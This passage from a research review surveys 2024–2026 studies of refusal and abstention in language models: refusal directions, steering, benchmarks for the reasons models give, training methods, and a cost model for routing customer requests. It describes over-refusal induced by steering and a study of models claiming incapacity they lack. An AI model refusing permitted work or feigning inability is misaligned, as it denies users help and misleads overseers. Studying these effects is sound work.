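The cosine of two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. A cosine of 0.75 corresponds to an angle of about 41°, and a cosine of 0.09 to about 85°. Hidden states have thousands of dimensions, and two random directions in such a space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative. A cosine of 0.09 is therefore weak, but probably not due to chance.

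In a transfer test, researchers train a detector to distinguish one kind of refusal prompt from control prompts, then try it on another kind. If it still works, the two kinds share something the detector can use. In a steering test, researchers add a direction to the model's hidden states while it replies and count how many more prompts the model declines. Steering can show that a direction affects behaviour, which a transfer test cannot.

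This work grew out of safety research. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared harmful with harmless instructions and found that one direction largely controlled whether chat models refused. Adding that direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Four studies from 2026 examine whether refusals for other reasons use the same direction.

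### Missing knowledge and harm

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built sets of four prompts with the same topic and format. One prompt asks about something invented or unsupported, one asks for something harmful or private, and each has a control that the model should answer. For example, four prompts asking for a phone number might name a company that doesn't exist, a private individual, and two organisations with public numbers.

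The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B, and a version of each that they had trained to refuse on both grounds. They kept only the 213 prompt sets for which all six models declined both refusal prompts and answered both controls.

The knowledge and safety directions were most similar at a layer between a quarter and half of the way through each network, where their cosine was between 0.70 and 0.79. The cosine was slightly lower in each specially trained model than in the original, so explicitly teaching both kinds of refusal had not merged the two directions.

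Son and colleagues also split each direction into a part shared with the other and a remainder, and found that the shared part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95 out of 1. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two directions with a cosine of *c* always have a shared part of length √((1 + *c*)/2), which is 0.71 even when they are perpendicular.

The transfer test adds independent evidence. The table gives the detectors' accuracy across the six models, where guessing would score 0.5.

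| Detector trained on | Tested on knowledge refusals | Tested on safety refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge refusals | 0.95–0.96 | 0.58–0.63 |
| Safety refusals | 0.80–0.86 | 0.82–0.86 |

A detector trained on safety refusals worked about as well on knowledge refusals as on new safety refusals. A detector trained on knowledge refusals was nearly perfect on new knowledge refusals but little better than guessing on safety refusals. Son and colleagues conclude that safety refusals depend more heavily on a shared component. Alternatively, the knowledge detector may have learned little beyond recognizing invented names, an easy clue that safety prompts do not contain. A misplaced decision boundary could also have lowered its accuracy on safety prompts, even if the detector still ranked them fairly well.

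The asymmetry appeared again in two newer models, in a second collection of matched prompts, and when the researchers reversed the order of training. But models trained on safety refusals before knowledge refusals lost much of their general ability and gave fewer correct answers, while the opposite order preserved both.

The part specific to knowledge refusals became prominent only in the last layers. Son and colleagues interpreted the directions by checking which output words each one made more likely. The shared direction favoured "sorry" and "regret". The difference between the two directions separated words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". They describe the process as "commit-then-specify", in which the model first commits to refusing and then specifies the grounds.

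That description fits how a model words its reply better than how it recognizes the problem. A model has to recognize that a name is unfamiliar or a request is harmful before it can decline on that ground, and detectors could already separate refusal prompts from controls in early layers. The model may choose its explanation in the late layers.

### Ambiguity, missing knowledge and harm

Itai and colleagues compared three reasons for abstaining, taken from the survey by Wen and colleagues: an ambiguous question, missing knowledge, and conflict with human values. To make a question ambiguous, they removed a clarifying detail, such as the year of a film called *Casino Royale*. For missing knowledge, they replaced a real name with an invented one. For conflict with human values, they paired a harmful instruction with a harmless one built on the same template. They computed a direction for each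 reason from 64 pairs and tested it on 128 others, mainly with Qwen3 4B.

Adding the ambiguity direction or the missing-knowledge direction in the middle layers made the model abstain more often on the corresponding prompts. Adding the harm direction could not increase abstention on harmful test prompts, because the model already declined all of them. Adding any of the three directions also made the model decline more of the questions it should have answered.

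Adding the ambiguity direction was useful in one example. Asked when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance, the model originally answered 1940. With the direction added, it noted in its reasoning that there were several pieces of legislation and asked which bill the user meant.

The directions also affected prompts of other kinds. Shifting hidden states along the ambiguity direction changed how often the model abstained on questions about invented names, but not on harmful requests. Shifts along the missing-knowledge or harm direction affected ambiguous questions, questions about invented names, and harmful requests. Random directions had no effect, so the changes did not come just from disturbing the model.

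Yet Itai and colleagues found small cosines between the directions, using the most effective layer for each: 0.19 between missing knowledge and harm, 0.16 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harm. These layers were up to three apart, which may have lowered the values a little, but they would still be far below Son and colleagues' 0.70 to 0.79 without that effect.

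Itai and colleagues also computed the directions from unrelated collections of prompts instead of matched pairs. The same amount of steering then had a consistently smaller effect, probably because differences in topic or style diluted the directions.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of refusals. Its eleven categories include hate speech, help with crimes, professional advice, incomplete requests, requests that treat the model as a person, and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. Another category, "unsupported" requests, is for tasks beyond the model's abilities, such as transcribing audio with a text-only model.

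The direction for each refusal category was computed from 32 refused prompts and 32 harmless ones. On Gemma 2 9B, repeated samples from the same category produced almost the same direction, with average cosines of at least 0.95. Directions for different categories were often much further apart, with cosines typically between 0.4 and 0.6. The directions formed two clusters, one for safety and content policy and one for missing abilities and unclear requests.

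The similarity between the "unsupported" and "harmful" directions depends on the choice of harmful prompts. Their cosine is 0.30 with harmful prompts from WildGuardMix, a safety data set, and 0.69 with those from CoCoNot, a data set of requests that a model should not simply fulfil. The unsupported requests also come from CoCoNot, while the harmless prompts used for both data sets come from WildGuardMix. Both CoCoNot directions therefore include the difference in style between the two data sets, which could make them look more alike. The two directions for harmful requests have a cosine of only 0.66. A single cosine between "safety" and another ground for refusal is hard to interpret without knowing where the prompts came from.

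Despite these differences, strong steering along any of the eleven directions had almost the same effect. On a test set of 200 prompts, it made Gemma decline 92% to 100% of the prompts it should refuse and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones. Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob. The directions differed more at a lower strength. Gemma then declined 38% to 40% of harmless prompts with the directions for missing abilities and unclear requests, and 56% to 82% with the others. But the directions that led to fewer wrong refusals generally needed only more strength to reach the same balance between right and wrong refusals as the others.

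The directions did change the reasons given for refusing. When steered along the "unsupported" direction, Gemma attributed all its refusals of a sample of harmful prompts to its own limitations. When steered along the direction for incomplete requests, it treated the request as unclear in 76% of its replies. The effect was weaker in Llama 3 8B, where no single explanation appeared in most replies under the "unsupported" direction. Each direction was tested on only 25 prompts.

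Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to explain how different directions could have similar effects. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features chosen from thousands, each with its own direction. They ranked the features by how much more often each was active on refused prompts than on answered ones. Of the 1,000 highest-ranked features in each category, nearly 900 were common to all eleven categories. Lists that long may include many features that barely distinguish refusals from answers, so the count probably overstates the overlap. More informatively, steering with only the ten best features for a category also increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts.

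### Questions with no possible answer

A model may detect a reason to decline and still answer. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, tested this with mathematics and code questions that have no valid answer under formal rules. One was the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined, but models often returned 0. Another called a text function on a number, which causes an error in Python, but models often returned "True".

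Du and Hu compared impossible questions with matched answerable ones in 11 models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. To discard topic, format and sentence structure, they found the 100 directions along which the answerable questions varied most and removed them from all the hidden states. They then computed a direction from the averages of what remained. Measuring how closely a new question's remaining hidden state aligned with this direction separated impossible from answerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.94.

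But the direction for impossibility was nearly separate from the direction for safety refusals, with an average cosine of only 0.087 and never more than 0.13. The models had information about impossibility before they began to reply. Du and Hu infer that the problem is routing, meaning that this information doesn't lead to the trained refusal.

Steering supports the view that the direction influences the model's responses. In Mistral 7B, adding it to answerable questions increased the share that the model treated as invalid by 33 percentage points in mathematics and 35 in code, compared with adding a random direction. Results for other models were less consistent, and in Qwen3 14B the method failed on mathematics. Explicit refusals such as "I cannot" hardly increased, even where the model became much more likely to describe a question as invalid.

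Models seem to acquire recognition and its separation from safety refusal mostly during pretraining, when they learn to predict text. Six models with only this training already distinguished impossible mathematics questions with an average AUROC of about 0.98. Later training to follow instructions raised the cosine similarity with the safety direction by only 0.037 on average.

### Why the results seem to conflict

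The studies' cosines vary with the way they selected their prompts:

| Study | Reason compared with harm | Only prompts the model refused? | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | Missing knowledge | Yes | 0.70–0.79 |
| Joad and colleagues | Unsupported requests | Yes | 0.30 or 0.69 |
| Itai and colleagues | Missing knowledge | No | 0.19 |
| Du and Hu | Impossible questions | No | 0.09 |

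Recognising a reason to decline is different from committing to a refusal. If a study uses only prompts that the model refuses, the directions it finds for knowledge refusals and safety refusals will both include the commitment as well as the reason. Suppose, for simplicity, that three coordinates of the hidden state represent commitment to refuse, missing knowledge and harm. Knowledge refusals differ from their controls by (3, 2, 0), and safety refusals by (3, 0, 2), so the cosine similarity between the two directions is 9/13, or about 0.69. If the model detects missing knowledge but answers anyway, the difference is only (0, 2, 0), and its cosine similarity with the safety direction is 0. The same model can therefore produce a high or low similarity, depending on whether it refuses when it detects missing knowledge.

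The choice of subspace also accounts for some of the gap. When Du and Hu kept the 100 directions, their average cosine was 0.24 instead of 0.087, and the highest of their 22 results was 0.78. They traced about 81% of the size of these full-space cosines to those directions, which suggests that much of the overlap came from features such as topic and format. But 0.24 is still far below Son and colleagues' range, so removing the directions cannot explain the whole difference.

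Du and Hu also tried to capture behaviour directly. Among the impossible questions, they compared those for which the model acknowledged the problem with those it answered as if nothing were wrong. The resulting direction had a cosine of 0.40 with the recognition direction but only 0.08 with safety refusal. The low similarity to safety refusal would count against a shared commitment if the models had been refusing, but they almost never refused outright. A reply such as "the cotangent is undefined" is correct and helpful, so a direction for acknowledging a mathematical error need not resemble one for declining to help.

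Shared wording is another possible source of high cosines. In the small Qwen model, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* found that a detector of knowledge refusals responded largely to the stock phrase the model was about to begin with. Two kinds of refusal could therefore look alike because both start with "I'm sorry". Shared wording is a less likely explanation for Son and colleagues' result, because their directions were most similar in the first half of the network, and the choice of words usually becomes clear in later layers.

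A low cosine doesn't prove that two mechanisms are separate. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2 2B about real and invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". They constructed two directions that each separated the real from the invented with an AUROC of about 1. The cosine between them was only 0.11, because many directions can carry the same information in a space this large.

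Galeone and colleagues found cosines of 0.12 to 0.20 between the directions for detecting an invented name and for refusing, across four small models. They built the refusal direction from a short list of opening words, such as "No" and "cannot", so these figures are not strictly comparable with the ones above. Their steering results fit the distinction between recognition and commitment better than the cosines alone. Adding the detection direction computed from hidden states led to more invented answers. When they steered with a detection direction built from opening words and rotated 15° towards refusal, Gemma declined 60% of questions about plausible-sounding invented names, up from 13%.

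These findings suggest that models have several ways of recognising a problem and a partly shared way of declining. The evidence is strongest for small models and obvious cases. Son and colleagues kept only prompts that every model refused, which excludes the borderline requests for which a model is most likely to recognise a problem without committing to a refusal, or the reverse.

### Features for known and unknown names

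Before these comparisons, researchers had found a more specific signal connected with knowledge refusals. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model gave at least two correct facts about it, and unknown if every answer was wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to look for features that were active on the last part of a name for one group but not the other.

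Some features worked across all four types of entity. One was active for the film *12 Angry Men* and the song "Yellow Submarine", and another for the invented *20 Angry Men* and "Turquoise Submarine". Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the 2-billion-parameter chat model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. It could even make the model refuse a question about a famous player. The autoencoders had learned these features from the model before its chat training, so chat training seems to have connected refusals to a signal that already existed.

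In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. As Itai and colleagues summarise it, a circuit for declining is active by default, and features for known entities suppress it. The model can hallucinate when those features activate by mistake. Suppose a customer asks the car dealer's assistant for the towing limit of a well-known car, and the model knows the car's name but not the limit. Recognising the name could still switch off the refusal, so familiarity with a name is not the same as confidence in an answer about it.

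Later studies confirm that models encode whether an entity is familiar. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026), a simple classifier used hidden states to predict whether an entity had appeared in the training data, and scored above 90% for models with more than 2 billion parameters. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) extended the work to Polish. A familiarity direction separated known from unfamiliar entities that were not used to compute it, with an AUROC of 0.80, and steering along it could raise refusals to their maximum. Steering along random directions at the same strength never produced a Polish refusal and often reduced the output to nonsense.

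It is less certain that models normally use the particular features that Ferrando and colleagues identified. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) reproduced the main findings on Gemma 2 2B. The known-entity and unknown-entity features still separated the two groups, with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.75. Strong steering along the unknown-entity feature raised abstention on 400 questions from 33% to 79%, but this pushed the feature far beyond any value it reached on ordinary questions. When Che and Li set the feature near the top of its normal range, abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, an effect they could not distinguish from zero.

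They then paired questions about known and unknown entities, and the model abstained 27.7 percentage points more often on the unknown ones. If a feature caused this difference, copying its value from the unknown question into the matched known one should reproduce most of the difference. Copying the unknown-entity feature reproduced 12% of it and copying the known-entity feature reproduced 5%, but neither result was clearly above zero. In a similar check, a safety refusal direction raised refusals by 29 points within its normal range, so the method can detect an effect when one is present.

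Another test compared questions that used different names for the same thing. Gemma answered more accurately, for example, when a question used the game title *Battlefield Play4Free* than when it used the abbreviation "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the whole hidden state at the end of the common name into the question using the other name recovered 10.6 of those points, while copying only the known-entity feature recovered none, so the relevant information was at that position but not in that one feature.

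Directions computed from averages accounted for more of the behaviour, but how much varied between models. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the value along a known–unknown direction reproduced 89% of the difference in abstention, compared with 27% in Gemma. The same caution applies to the steering results in the comparisons of refusals. If a strong push along any refusal-related direction makes a model decline everything, the result does not show which directions the model uses without intervention.

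Some data sets also make internal signals look more specific than they are. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) examined two collections of questions about things nobody knows, including SelfAware, on which Wagner's hidden-state readouts did best. A classifier given only the words separated the unknown questions in both collections with an AUROC of 0.94. Some internal signal remained after the researchers removed everything in the hidden states that the words could predict, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92 on SelfAware. But the study does not settle whether models represent such questions separately from other unanswerable ones.

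### Refusals based on an assigned remit

Most of this work compares refusals due to missing knowledge with refusals due to harm. Researchers have hardly examined refusals of requests outside a model's assigned scope. Joad and colleagues' "unsupported" category covers requests that a model cannot fulfil, not ones that its operator has excluded.

Existing results do not show whether remit refusals share a mechanism with other kinds of refusal. They might resemble safety refusals, since both involve something the model could do but should not, which is how von Recum and colleagues classify them. Or the two might share only the general commitment to decline. Lei and colleagues computed a direction by reversing agents' remits on OffTopicEval, but they used it to improve the agents' scores, not to compare kinds of refusal.

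The two system prompts proposed for the missing experiment on confidence, one limiting the model to repairs and the other to financing, would also provide good controls here. A researcher could ask the model repair and financing questions under both prompts, then subtract the average hidden state for in-scope questions from the average for out-of-scope ones. Each topic and each prompt would appear equally often in both averages, so their separate effects would largely cancel, leaving the effect of the mismatch between question and scope.

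The researcher would need to analyse the out-of-scope requests that the model declines separately from those it answers. If different refusals share a commitment to decline, the direction for the declined requests should align with the directions for knowledge and safety refusals, and detectors trained on those refusals should also work on the declined requests. The direction for the answered requests would show whether the model had recognised that they were out of scope.

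## Whether models can say why they are declining

A model may have an accurate internal signal for each reason to decline and still give the user the wrong reason. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's assistant for a car's luggage capacity, and the model doesn't know it. If the assistant replies that the question is unclear, the customer will reword it instead of checking the manual, which has the figure. A program that acts on the stated reason would make a similar mistake and ask the customer to clarify instead of starting a search.

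The reasons models give for declining need to be tested separately. Ling and colleagues found that when three models abstained on solvable logic problems, they nearly always said the problems had no answer. Other benchmarks cover more models and more kinds of questions.

### A flaw in the question or a limit of the model

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, built UA-Bench, a set of more than 3,500 questions. The model reasons step by step and then gives one of three outputs:

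- an answer;
- "Data Uncertain", if the question is ambiguous or lacks information needed for a single answer;
- "Model Uncertain", if the question has a single answer but the model cannot work it out.

There is no label for a request outside the remit, so the benchmark covers only unanswerable questions and the model's own limits.

The answerable questions are Olympiad-level maths problems and factual questions that usually require a web search or a set of documents. The models get no tools, so they fail many of these questions. The unanswerable questions come from SelfAware and from maths problems with a necessary condition removed. For each model, Ren and colleagues treat "Model Uncertain" as the correct label for the answerable questions it fails.

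They compute an F1 score for each label, which combines precision and recall. For "Data Uncertain", let *r* be the share of unanswerable questions that get the label, and *f* the share of failed answerable questions that get it. Recall is *r*, precision is *r*/(*r* + *f*), and the score simplifies to

F1 = 2*r* / (1 + *r* + *f*).

The formula for "Model Uncertain" is the same with the two groups of questions swapped. Suppose a model produces these results:

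| | "Data Uncertain" | "Model Uncertain" | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 unanswerable questions | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 answerable questions it failed | 20 | 10 | 20 |

For "Data Uncertain", *r* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.4, so the F1 is 1.6/2.2, or 0.73. For "Model Uncertain", *r* is 0.2 and *f* is 0.1, so the F1 is 0.4/1.3, or 0.31. This model recognises most flawed questions but seldom reports that a question is beyond its ability.

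The table gives percentages for some of the 18 models tested, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately.

| Model | Knowledge: flawed question | Knowledge: own limit | Reasoning: flawed question | Reasoning: own limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 66.6 | 82.3 | 80.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 29.0 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 69.8 | 48.9 | 60.2 | 89.5 |
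| Qwen3-8B, no extended reasoning | 69.8 | 4.0 | 73.1 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 73.2 | 53.2 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 67.9 | 40.5 | 68.1 | 0.0 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that models are reasonably good at recognising flawed questions and much less reliable at recognising their own limits. But a model can score fairly well on flawed questions without telling the two apart. A model that labelled every question "Data Uncertain" would have *r* = *f* = 1 and score 67 on flawed questions and 0 on its own limits. Qwen3-8B's scores on knowledge questions, 69.8 and 4.0, are close to that. A model that declined every question and chose between the two labels at random would score about 50 on both. The average of the two scores was below 50 for eight of the 18 models on knowledge questions and for nine on reasoning questions, partly because models also lose marks for answering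 wrongly.

The choice of maths problems also makes the task easier. The unanswerable problems are altered versions of standard exercises, while the answerable ones are from Olympiads, so a model could often choose the right label from the style of the problem alone.

Ren and colleagues found that models confused flaws in a question with their own limitations, and that the error ran in both directions. One problem states how much chocolate Marissa makes relative to Ruiz but gives no amount for either person. Models often introduced symbols for the missing amounts and then attributed the failure to their own inability to find them. Another question asks which joke someone removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a leap day before 2008. It has a definite answer, but models that couldn't give it often called the question vague or unverifiable.

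Having to give a reason did not seem to change how often models declined. On one of the factual data sets, Qwen3-4B and GPT-5 mini declined about as often when they could only say "I don't know" as when they had to choose between the two labels.

### The effect of extended reasoning

The two versions of Qwen3-235B differ most sharply. The version with extended reasoning solved slightly more of the answerable maths problems (80.0% against 78.9%) but scored 0.0 for recognising its own limits, while the other version scored 84.8. The developer trained the two versions separately, so longer reasoning alone does not explain the difference.

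Smaller Qwen3 models can run with extended reasoning on or off. Switching it on lowered the same score on maths from 52.2 to 35.0 for the 32-billion-parameter model and from 24.5 to 18.7 for the 8-billion one. On knowledge questions, it raised their scores from 55.2 to 65.0 and from 4.0 to 35.6, respectively. GPT-5 mini, which also uses extended reasoning, had the highest score of all for its own limits on maths. Extended reasoning therefore doesn't always make models worse at this.

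Ren and colleagues suggest that training for strong reasoning teaches a model to expect that a solution exists, and that the model then attributes its failures to the question. The second claim doesn't fit well with the first, because a model that expected a solution would be more likely to give a wrong answer than to call the question flawed. Qwen3-235B's score of 0.0 shows that it never used "Model Uncertain" correctly on these problems, but not whether it gave a wrong answer or called the question flawed instead.

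### Training models to give the right reason

As a remedy, Ren and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training strengthens the ones that earn more reward. Of the 5,000 maths problems they prepared, some were in their original form, some were rewritten to be far too hard, and some were missing a condition. A correct answer or a correct label earned 1 point. Labelling an ordinary problem "Model Uncertain" earned 0, and any other response lost 1 point.

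If a model has a probability *p* of solving an ordinary problem, its average score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1. Declining scores 0, so the model should answer only if *p* is above 0.5. This is Chow's rule with a rejection cost of 0.5, except that the model gets the 0 only if it gives the right kind of reason. Calling a sound problem flawed scores −1, the same as a wrong answer.

The training worked fairly well. With extended reasoning, Qwen3-8B's score for recognising its own limits rose from 18.7 to 60.8 on maths and from 35.6 to 54.1 on knowledge questions, even though it was trained only on maths. Accuracy hardly changed. Qwen3-4B improved from 23.3 to 53.5 on maths but only from 7.6 to 20.7 on knowledge. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B only on answerable problems, its score for recognising flawed maths problems fell from 68.6 to 21.4, so ordinary maths training can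 make the labels worse.

### Missing documents, ambiguity and ability

"Model Uncertain" covers both missing facts and weak reasoning, which call for different remedies. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) separates the two in a benchmark called ConfuseBench. Its 650 cases cover failures caused by missing documents, an ambiguous question, or lack of ability. A case counts as lack of ability if a model fails even when given the right documents. The model being tested indicates the cause by choosing to search, ask the user, or reason step by step.

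The best of six models, Qwen2.5 72B, chose correctly in 55% of cases, and GPT-4o in 49%. Llama 3 70B was correct in 41%, barely more than the 38% it would have scored by always asking the user. It recognised 97% of the ambiguous questions, but only 12% of the cases with missing documents and 2% of the cases caused by lack of ability. No model in the detailed breakdown recognised more than 20% of the ability cases.

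Irrelevant documents made the problem worse. When a clear request for the best yoga class in New York came with documents about classes in London, a model might ask whether the user meant London. Liu and colleagues interpret this as the model giving more weight to the documents than to the question.

Asking for the cause indirectly gave better results. The model first writes the follow-up question it most needs answered. If that question has one factual answer, the system searches for it. If it has several reasonable answers, the system asks the user, and if it repeats the original question, the system treats the problem as a lack of ability. This method raised accuracy from 49% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 41% to 55% for Llama 3 70B.

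*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) infers the cause of a model's uncertainty from several of its responses, also without asking it for a label. In cases the method attributed to ambiguity, clarifying the question reduced uncertainty by 37% for Llama 3 8B and 42% for GPT-3.5. The reduction was smaller in cases attributed to missing knowledge, as expected if the attributions are right.

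### Reasoning training and abstention

A model can only give a reason for declining if it declines, and training for reasoning can make that less likely. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 data sets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, in six scenarios:

- nobody knows the answer;
- the question has a false premise;
- the answer may have changed since the model's training;
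- the answer depends on personal opinion;
- the context lacks a necessary detail;
- the user's intention is unclear.

One question in the benchmark asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight. A response counts as an abstention if it avoids a definite answer, for instance by asking for the weight or admitting uncertainty. The benchmark does not score the reason, so a model that declined because it wrongly thought the request was unsafe could still get full credit.

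Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models with additional reasoning training, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1, abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They often gave a definite answer even when they had expressed uncertainty in their written reasoning. In another series of models, saved at successive training stages, abstention got worse at the stage that rewards answers a program can verify.

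All these models date from early 2025 or before. Work from 2026 has measured the problem more precisely and found ways to reduce it. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that two reasoning models noted in their written reasoning that information was missing in 45% and 53% of cases, but abstained in only 19% and 21%. When they answered, they had often already written down the correct reason for declining.

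The stated reasons were much better when models did abstain. Five annotators checked 200 such responses and found that all 200 identified the missing condition. For questions of this kind, failing to decline appears to be a bigger problem than declining for the wrong reason.

Gu and colleagues trained the models to judge first whether a question is answerable, and to stop immediately if it is not. Abstention rose to 88.5% for a DeepSeek model and 72.4% for a Qwen model, in both cases almost equal to the share of problems detected. The training also reduced correct answers to well-formed questions, from 91.8% to 86.8% for the DeepSeek model and from 97.5% to 93.4% for the Qwen model.

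Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found that models usually noticed missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning and then kept going. Their training reward penalises the excess:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*)/*n*.

Here *n* is the number of sentences in the reasoning and *k* is the first sentence that identifies missing information. If a model notices the gap in sentence 10 and correctly abstains, the reward is about 0.92 if it stops after 12 sentences and 0.63 if it continues to 40. In tests on four models with 4 or 8 billion parameters, the reward increased abstention by an average of 15 or 18 points (the paper gives both figures). It shortened the reasoning by 44% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by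 3 points, while a simple length penalty lowered accuracy by 9.

In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) add a stage before the usual maths training. The model learns to judge which of two attempts at the same problem has more trustworthy reasoning, using about 70,000 comparisons labelled by a stronger model. This teaches it to recognise bad reasoning rather than specific refusal phrases. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 5.6 points higher on abstention and 2.2 points higher on maths than one with standard training.

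These methods reduce the conflict between reasoning and abstaining, but the reported gains are in whether models decline. Only the training by Ren and colleagues directly rewards a model for distinguishing a flawed question from its own limits.

### How instructions and training affect stated reasons

Models can give very different reasons for declining the same requests. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, gave 16 models the same 200 harmful prompts. Across all refusals, 70% cited ethics, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the model's rules and 1% claimed inability. But Claude Opus 4.6 cited ethics in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, while those from early 2026 apologised in at most 4%. Differences this large probably come from how developers trained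 the models to phrase refusals. The study did not test whether the stated reasons were true.

Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, examined whether an irrelevant instruction can lead a model to give the wrong reason for declining. They asked three models 900 harmless questions that could not be answered from the accompanying pictures. In one condition, they told the models to refuse unsafe requests and answer benign ones normally. The models then sometimes cited safety, though in no more than 2.4% of responses. They never did so without this instruction.

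The safety instruction had a larger effect on whether the smallest model declined. Its refusal rate rose from 13.9% to 27.1% when the instruction came before the question. Only 1.3% of its responses cited safety, while the share that correctly cited insufficient evidence rose from 8.6% to 16.0%. When the model declined, the reason it gave usually still fitted the question.

Moving an instruction from before the question to after it also changed the type of response for 21% to 32% of questions. Most of these changes were between answering and declining. For 5% to 9% of all questions, the model declined both times but gave a different type of reason.

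Suresh and colleagues also trained the models on examples of refusals. Afterwards, the smallest model declined 789 of the 900 questions and correctly cited insufficient evidence every time. But in 28% of its responses, it both refused and tried to answer.

### Mixed signals or trained wording

A model may give a wrong reason because its internal signals for different problems are mixed together, or because it can tell the problems apart but has learned to describe them badly. The evidence suggests that wording accounts for much of the tendency to call sound questions unclear. When a model chose the wrong cause, Liu and colleagues could often identify the right one from its follow-up question. Training on maths problems also improved labels on factual questions, which is easier to explain if the models already had some of the relevant information.

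Experiments on hidden states suggest the same conclusion. Wagner could use readouts of these states to distinguish unanswerable questions from ones the model got wrong, at least on SelfAware. The steering experiments by Joad and colleagues and the late, refusal-specific features found by Son and colleagues also suggest that a model's explanation can change while the problem stays the same.

Wording less convincingly explains why models fail to recognise the limits of their ability. To label a question "Model Uncertain", a model must predict that it will get a sound question wrong. Wagner's readouts were less accurate at predicting such errors than at detecting unanswerable questions. A model with a weak signal of its own errors would often miss its limits even if it had learned to describe them perfectly.

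Outside observers also have difficulty telling whether a model that claims ignorance actually lacks the information. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) describes a model that declined in policy-sensitive areas despite showing the relevant ability elsewhere. Its findings cast doubt on the explanation that the model simply lacked information, but an exploratory study of a single case cannot rule out that explanation.

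A direct test would compare a model's stated reason for declining with a readout of its hidden states on the same questions. If the model called a sound question unclear but the readout classified it correctly, the fault would lie in how the model worded its reason or used the signal. If the readout made the same mistake, the signal itself would more likely be at fault. The sound and flawed questions would need matched wording.

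## Which signal should trigger which response

An assistant that has identified why it shouldn't simply answer can search, ask the user a question, hand the request to a human, or redirect the user to someone who handles such requests. Each response has drawbacks, and the best one depends on both how likely the answer is to be right and how likely the request is to be out of scope.

### A cost example

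Suppose a car dealer's assistant estimates two numbers for every request: *p*, the chance that its draft answer is right, and *q*, the chance that the request is outside its remit. The dealer sets these costs, in arbitrary units:

| Outcome | Cost |
|---|---|
| Wrong answer to a request inside the remit | 10 |
| Any answer to a request outside the remit | 8 |
| Handover to a human | 3 |
| Clarifying question | 1 |
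| Redirecting a user whose request is outside the remit | 0.5 |
| Redirecting a user whose request is inside the remit | 6 |

A right answer inside the remit costs nothing. The expected costs are therefore

- answering: 10(1 − *q*)(1 − *p*) + 8*q*;
- redirecting: 0.5*q* + 6(1 − *q*);
- handing over: 3.

One customer asks for a Python script, with *p* = 0.99 and *q* = 0.95. Another asks for a tyre pressure without giving the car's model year, with *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.02. Asking for the year would raise *p* to 0.9.

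| Response | Python script | Tyre pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 7.6 | 4.1 |
| Redirect | 0.78 | 5.9 |
| Hand over | 3 | 3 |
| Ask, then answer | 8.6 | 2.1 |

The assistant should redirect the first customer and ask the second one a question. A threshold on *p* alone can't produce this result. If a third customer asks about opening hours, with *p* = 0.95 and *q* = 0.02, the expected loss from answering is only 0.65, so the assistant should answer. But any threshold low enough to allow this answer would also allow the script, because the assistant is even more confident about the script.

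Requiring at least a 0.7 chance that an answer is both correct and permitted would hold back both drafts, which score about 0.05 and 0.59, but it wouldn't determine how to respond to each customer. Handing both requests to a human would cost 6, while redirecting one customer and asking the other a question would cost 2.9.

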